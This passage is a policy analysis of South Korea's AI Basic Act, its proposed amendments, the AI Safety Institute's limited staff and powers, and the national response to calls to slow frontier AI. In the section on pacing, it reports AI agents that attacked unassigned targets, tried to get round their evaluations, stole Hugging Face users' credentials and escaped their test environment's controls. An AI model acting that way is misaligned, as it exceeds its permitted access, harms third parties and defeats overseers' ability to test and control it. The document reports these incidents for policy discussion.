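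ITIF supports the Act's strategy and most of its industrial policy, but thinks its duties are too blunt. It argues that:

- The definition of an AI system is so broad that it could cover ordinary software that makes predictions.
- People can easily remove labels, and labels do not stop disinformation or harmful deepfakes.
- Training compute is a poor measure of risk, because small changes after training can make a model much more capable, and better chips and algorithms will make any threshold out of date.
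- The high-impact rules reward paperwork, when the government should test whether systems are safe and fair in use.

ITIF wants the AI Safety Institute to test systems after companies have put them into use, in place of the computing threshold.

The point about compute is strong, but it does not by itself support lighter rules. If compute predicts risk badly, some dangerous models will fall below 10^26, and Article 32 will not cover them. The Enforcement Decree's two extra conditions do not fix this, because they can only exempt more models. Testing after release would find many everyday failures, but it is a poor substitute for checks before release if the worry is a system that people can no longer control.

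Korean business also wants changes. On 29 October 2026, the Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reported that the Federation of Korean Industries had asked for 19 changes and had objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers. Internal systems are already exempt from the notice and labelling rules, so the complaint is probably about the duties for high-impact AI, which could cover hiring software.

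Some legislators think the Act does too little. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Seven had gone to the science committee by 7 August. They include the following:

| Sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | Let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety |
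| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) may do, and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Require public bodies to check security and control access when they use AI |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Treat AI that strongly influences the assignment or management of workers as high-impact |
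| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Require machine-readable labels from developers and visible ones from service providers |
| Lee Hoon-gi, Democratic Party | State that developers may train AI on data that is not personal |

The first four proposals would add duties or controls, and the next two would lighten or clarify the labelling rules. The split does not follow party lines. Kim Sung-won, Kim Woo-young, Ahn Cheol-soo and Lee Hoon-gi each sponsored one of the original 19 bills, so some of the people who wrote the Act already want to change it.

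Kim Sung-won's bill would do most for the safety of powerful models. It would let the state act because of the danger a model poses, so it could cover models that Article 32 misses. However, officials would need good tests to recognise that danger.

### Amendments since the Act took effect

The amendments that have become law are mainly about promotion. The National Assembly passed a set of them on 30 December 2025, before the Act was even in force, and most of the practical measures took effect on 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes what they do:

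- Public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy goods and services.
- The state can help people pay for AI services if they would otherwise struggle to use them. The draft decree included disabled people, people aged 65 or over, job seekers and students outside the Seoul region.
- Ministries can use a public venture capital fund to support AI start-ups.
- Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with state support.

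None of these adds a safety duty for AI companies. In October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported that another amendment had passed, which requires state-funded projects to share their training data through AI Hub, a public platform.

On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for future AI laws. Members of the current National Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026). The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. Ha Jung-woo said this would make the rules predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, the Electronic Times reported.

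The committee made an exception for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover, and said it would consider separate laws for those areas first. It also allowed for a separate law where speed matters to industry, as with AI data centres.

The principles guide ministries and do not bind the National Assembly, so the summer's bills can still pass. The bills would amend the Act, which is the form of legislation the committee prefers. But the committee said that rules for companies should clarify existing standards more than add duties, which counts against the bills on high-risk models and AI agents. It promised fast legislation where the misuse of AI becomes a real threat to life, safety or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it. This approach could work well for deepfakes or fraud, where the government can learn from early cases. It is less suited to the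 loss of control that the ministry gave as the reason for Article 32, because it could be too late to act once the first serious case has happened.

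## Does the top-three goal leave room for safety?

The goal leaves room for safety research and testing, as long as these do not slow Korean developers down. The National AI Strategy Committee took this position on 1 October 2026, when it rejected calls for slower development and promised faster safety work instead. Much of that work falls to the AI Safety Institute, which had six technical evaluators at the time and cannot compel companies to act.

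### An institute without powers over companies

South Korea and the United Kingdom held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and Yoon announced that South Korea would found its own AI safety institute. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the launch that it was not a regulator. He wanted it to help Korean AI companies by reducing risks that could hold them back in world markets.

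Article 12 of the AI Basic Act gives the institute its legal basis. ITIF lists the institute's tasks as analysing risks, developing standards and techniques for safety evaluation, and cooperating with other countries. None of these lets the institute order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Article 40 gives the science ministry the power to carry out inspections and demand data, but the ministry has suspended most investigations during the grace period. ITIF thinks the National Assembly should amend Article 12 so that the institute can test systems in use and publish what it finds.

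For now the institute works with what companies agree to show it. In December 2025 the science ministry published the results of a safety test that the institute and a Korean standards body ran on Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the internet company Kakao. The testers used separate sets of prompts about violent or discriminatory content and about dangerous uses such as weapons. The ministry said Kanana was safer than two foreign models of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. The foreign models were more than a year old by then, and all three models were small. The result is reassuring about Kakao's product, but we can learn very little from it about the risks of the most powerful systems.

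In June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which already had agreements with institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. According to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026), the two sides will work on a global framework for evaluation and exchange technical information, so that tests can reflect Korean language and society. Such tests are needed because a model can refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Korean. But IANS does not mention access to models before their release, which would give the institute much more than shared methods.

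Kim Myung-joo has lately placed more emphasis on the public. In a November 2026 interview with Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea, he said that AI's risks were only beginning and that people who do not use it would become victims too. He argued that if the state wants to turn the country into an AI society, people need somewhere to take their new worries.

### Six evaluators and less than 30 billion won

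The staff figure comes from Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국*. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명* (2026) gave figures of 200 for the United Kingdom and 34 for the United States, and added that the Korean institute also had far less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts. The British figure may include people who do not test models, but even if only a quarter of the 200 test them, Britain has more than eight times as many evaluators as South Korea.

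Another Democratic legislator, Lee Ju-hee, obtained a breakdown of the science ministry's proposed 9.43 trillion won for 2027. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (Park, 2026) reported that more than 6 trillion won was for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won was for AI safety and trust, a 224-fold difference. The safety figure covers the whole field, so the institute's budget is probably smaller.

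This ratio exaggerates the neglect of safety, because chips are expensive and safety research needs fewer of them. The planned frontier model project gives a better idea of the government's priorities. One per cent of its 4.7 trillion won would be 47 billion won, more than the ministry's entire safety and trust budget. The government could therefore double safety spending without noticeably slowing the project.

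### The Action Plan's safety tasks

The Korea AI Action Plan gives much of its security work to the science ministry and the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency. The National AI Strategy Committee set these tasks, among others:

| Lead body | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry | Set up a centre, led by the private sector, for sharing information on AI security threats | End of 2026 |
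| Science ministry | Build a system for continuous checks on Korean AI models | End of 2026 |
| Science ministry and privacy commission | Work out how to stop AI agents and physical AI from malfunctioning, misusing their permissions or getting round rules | End of 2026 |
| National Intelligence Service | Build a red-teaming system for AI in the public sector, with private security companies and ethical hackers | Mid-2027 |
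| Privacy commission | Prevent leaks from high-impact AI that learns from personal data | End of 2027 |
| National Intelligence Service | Prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could create | No date |

Most of this is ordinary security, which protects AI systems from attackers and people from attackers who use AI. The task on agents comes closest to the problem of AI systems escaping human control. The continuous checks could matter even more if testers look for dangerous abilities as well as weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

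The committee also wants the national superintelligence institute set up by the end of 2026. Its recommendation covers top researchers, funding, independence and changes to the law, but does not mention safety. So South Korea could have one institute to build the most powerful AI and a much weaker one to test it.

### The call to "pace the frontier"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, summarised it in the Electronic Times' *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026). Amodei argued that AI was starting to speed up AI research. He also pointed to AI agents that had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, or tried to get round their evaluations.

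Lee described two such incidents. In May 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test stole the credentials of users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, several agents got past the controls of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems without permission.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed sympathy with Amodei's argument the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed or doubted the idea of a coordinated slowdown.

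The pacing debate reached South Korea within two days. In *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI*, Jeong Hyeon-jeong (2026) wrote that the country could not risk slowing down while it was chasing the United States and China. She also thought that the ability to test and control AI might become a new standard of competition. She proposed "safe acceleration" (안전한 가속), which means improving AI and the tools for controlling it at the same time.

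### The seminar of 1 October

The committee held its seminar on the pacing debate on 1 October, with about 70 people from ministries, research institutes and companies. It called its position "speed responsibility" (속도 책임론), a play on the Korean name of the debate. South Korea would continue development while building the technology and institutions to assess and control risks. The Electronic Times reported that the committee had the top-three goal in mind, since the country had to chase the two leaders and compete with rivals for third place.

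Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice chair, acknowledged that the risks had grown. But he said safe frontier AI capability was "not a choice but a necessity" for entering the top three and making South Korea irreplaceable in the AI supply chain.

Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, warned that slowing down at home could make the gap with foreign companies permanent and deepen South Korea's dependence on them. Reports differ slightly on what he wanted instead. According to iNews24, he said the country should first obtain AI that can improve itself and then consider pacing, including safeguards in line with global trends. Kim Dong-won writes that Kim Sung-hoon proposed preparing safeguards while developing such AI. The difference matters because self-improving AI is one of the things that worried Amodei, and safeguards may come too late if they come only after South Korea has it.

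Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, made the strongest case for new measures. He argued that existing rules sort AI by area of use or by computing power, and that neither method works for general-purpose systems that are hard to predict. He has a good point, because the science ministry believed in January that no model in the world met the conditions of Article 32. Lee Han-ul, vice president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, wanted South Korea to be able to evaluate and control models independently, and also to cooperate with other countries.

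None of the speakers in these reports argued for a slowdown. Some had a commercial interest in the outcome. Upstage is one of the three teams left in the national AI model project, and more testing would bring business to companies like Lee's.

### Does the committee's argument work?

The committee's case has three premises:

1. South Korea is behind the leaders.
2. If it slowed down alone, the gap would grow.
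3. It needs frontier capability of its own to judge and control the risks of advanced AI.

South Korea is behind by almost every measure of model development, but this gives the committee's argument less support than it needs. Amodei's call was about the frontier, which Korean developers have not reached. If the leading companies slowed down, Korean companies could continue for some time before they had to slow down too, and would catch up in the meantime. A country in this position has good reason to support a slowdown by the leaders, unless the rules also stop followers from closing the gap.

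**Slowing down alone would widen the gap.** This is also true, but Zuckerberg and Huang objected to a coordinated slowdown. The committee's premise is a reason for South Korea not to pause alone, but it doesn't settle whether the government should support a joint pause.

It is also unclear how much a short delay would matter. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임*, reports that Ha said on 8 September that the "golden time" for AI would last at least until 2030. In April 2024, ministries had used the same phrase for the next three years. If the decisive period can be extended by three years, a few months of safety testing would probably not decide the race. South Korea also loses time in other ways. On the day of the seminar, ZDNet Korea reported in a headline that 70 per cent of government-supported GPUs were running at less than half capacity.

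The most doubtful premise is that South Korea needs its own frontier AI to judge risk and to control it, because this combines two abilities. To judge a model, a state needs skilled testers, enough computing power and access to the model, but not a competing product.

The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) shows that this can work. It builds no frontier models for sale, but it tests global companies' newest models. In November 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release. According to Kim Dong-won, Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told a BBC podcast in October 2026 that Britain should lead work on international AI safety standards.

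The British example has limits. London is home to Google DeepMind, so the institute can recruit people with experience in frontier AI. The institute also depends on companies' cooperation, and a country with less to offer them might not get the same access. But South Korea has some influence because it makes memory chips that every leading developer needs.

Building a rival model could even make access harder. The state plans to take an equity stake in the frontier project, and an American company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to a government that owns part of a competitor. Kim Dong-won reported in September that South Korea also hoped to become a "third-party evaluator" that could examine American and Chinese systems if the two countries could not check each other's. Both countries would need to trust South Korea, which is harder if it is competing with them.

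South Korea has limited control over a model that runs on servers in another country. It cannot retrain the model, switch it off, or stop that country from cutting off access. Ha originally raised the risk of losing access on 31 August, nearly two weeks before Amodei's essay, when he told reporters that South Korea had to be able to make competitive AI in case it lost the strongest foreign models. According to iNews24, he expected more export controls as models such as Anthropic's Mythos became better at hacking. This is a reasonable argument for a secure supply of AI, but it does not address safety. The government wanted a frontier model before the pacing debate began, and the debate gave it another reason.

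### Could every country in the race say the same?

Any country competing for third place could make the committee's argument. Britain, France, Canada and Singapore are all behind the two leaders, would fall further behind if they slowed down alone, and could say they need their own models to control risk. China could say much the same about the United States. If every government accepts the argument, none of them slows down, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. This is a standard collective action problem, and the usual solution is an agreement.

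The committee could have made the better argument that a South Korean pause would do little for the world's safety, because the most dangerous models come from other countries. This argument holds while Korean models are well behind the frontier. It would weaken if the frontier project succeeded, so the government would have to reconsider the question in 2027 or soon after.

### International commitments

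South Korea's rivals have signed joint declarations despite competing in AI. On 21 September 2026, leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland posted. It asks for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. South Korea was not among the first signatories, though the statement remained open to others.

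South Korea also did not sign the Paris Call of 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, none of them Korean. The signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut their models down, including during training.

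Britain, France, Canada and Singapore, the rivals Ha had named for third place, each signed at least one of the two texts. Signing put them at little disadvantage, since neither text requires anyone to slow down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. South Korea's absence may therefore have little practical effect, and the United States and China did not sign either. But South Korea's absence fits badly with Lee Han-ul's advice to cooperate abroad and with the hope of becoming a trusted evaluator.

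It is also a change from 2024. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit as part of the groundwork for the new declaration. In those commitments, sixteen companies, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. So two of South Korea's largest technology companies had already accepted a conditional form of pacing at a summit their government co-hosted. None of the three teams left in the national AI model project was among the sixteen.

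### After the seminar

The government announced the frontier project on 2 October, one day after the seminar. Work on the safety half of "speed responsibility" has moved more slowly. On 6 November the committee held its first full meeting since it adopted the Action Plan in February. Its main decision was to adopt the principles for AI legislation. These discourage new duties for companies, which makes it harder to close the legal gap Choi described five weeks earlier.

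The Seoul Shinmun lists "cyber resilience" (the ability to withstand and recover from cyberattacks) and a response to superintelligence among the meeting's topics. The committee probably plans to pursue both through the task forces for core AI projects that the Electronic Times mentioned. Task forces can prepare good policy, but they do not add evaluators or give the AI Safety Institute new powers.

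Some Koreans argue that safety would help the country reach its goal. At an October discussion organised by the Electronic Times, participants said that South Korea could stand out through "moral leadership" and compete abroad on safety and trust. Kim Myung-joo made a similar argument when the institute opened. The argument could persuade a government that cares about exports, but it works best for risks that customers notice, such as leaks and wrong answers. Buyers have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

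Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs the International Association for AI Ethics, a Korean group, told Pressian in a December interview that South Korea regulated AI less than the United States or China and needed a "control tower" to think about safety. The first claim is debatable, since South Korea has a general AI law, but it is easier to defend while the government is not imposing fines. At the seminar, Ha had already offered the committee for the control tower role and promised to coordinate policy across the government to balance catching up with security. The same committee would then be in charge of both reaching the top three and deciding when the race had become too dangerous.
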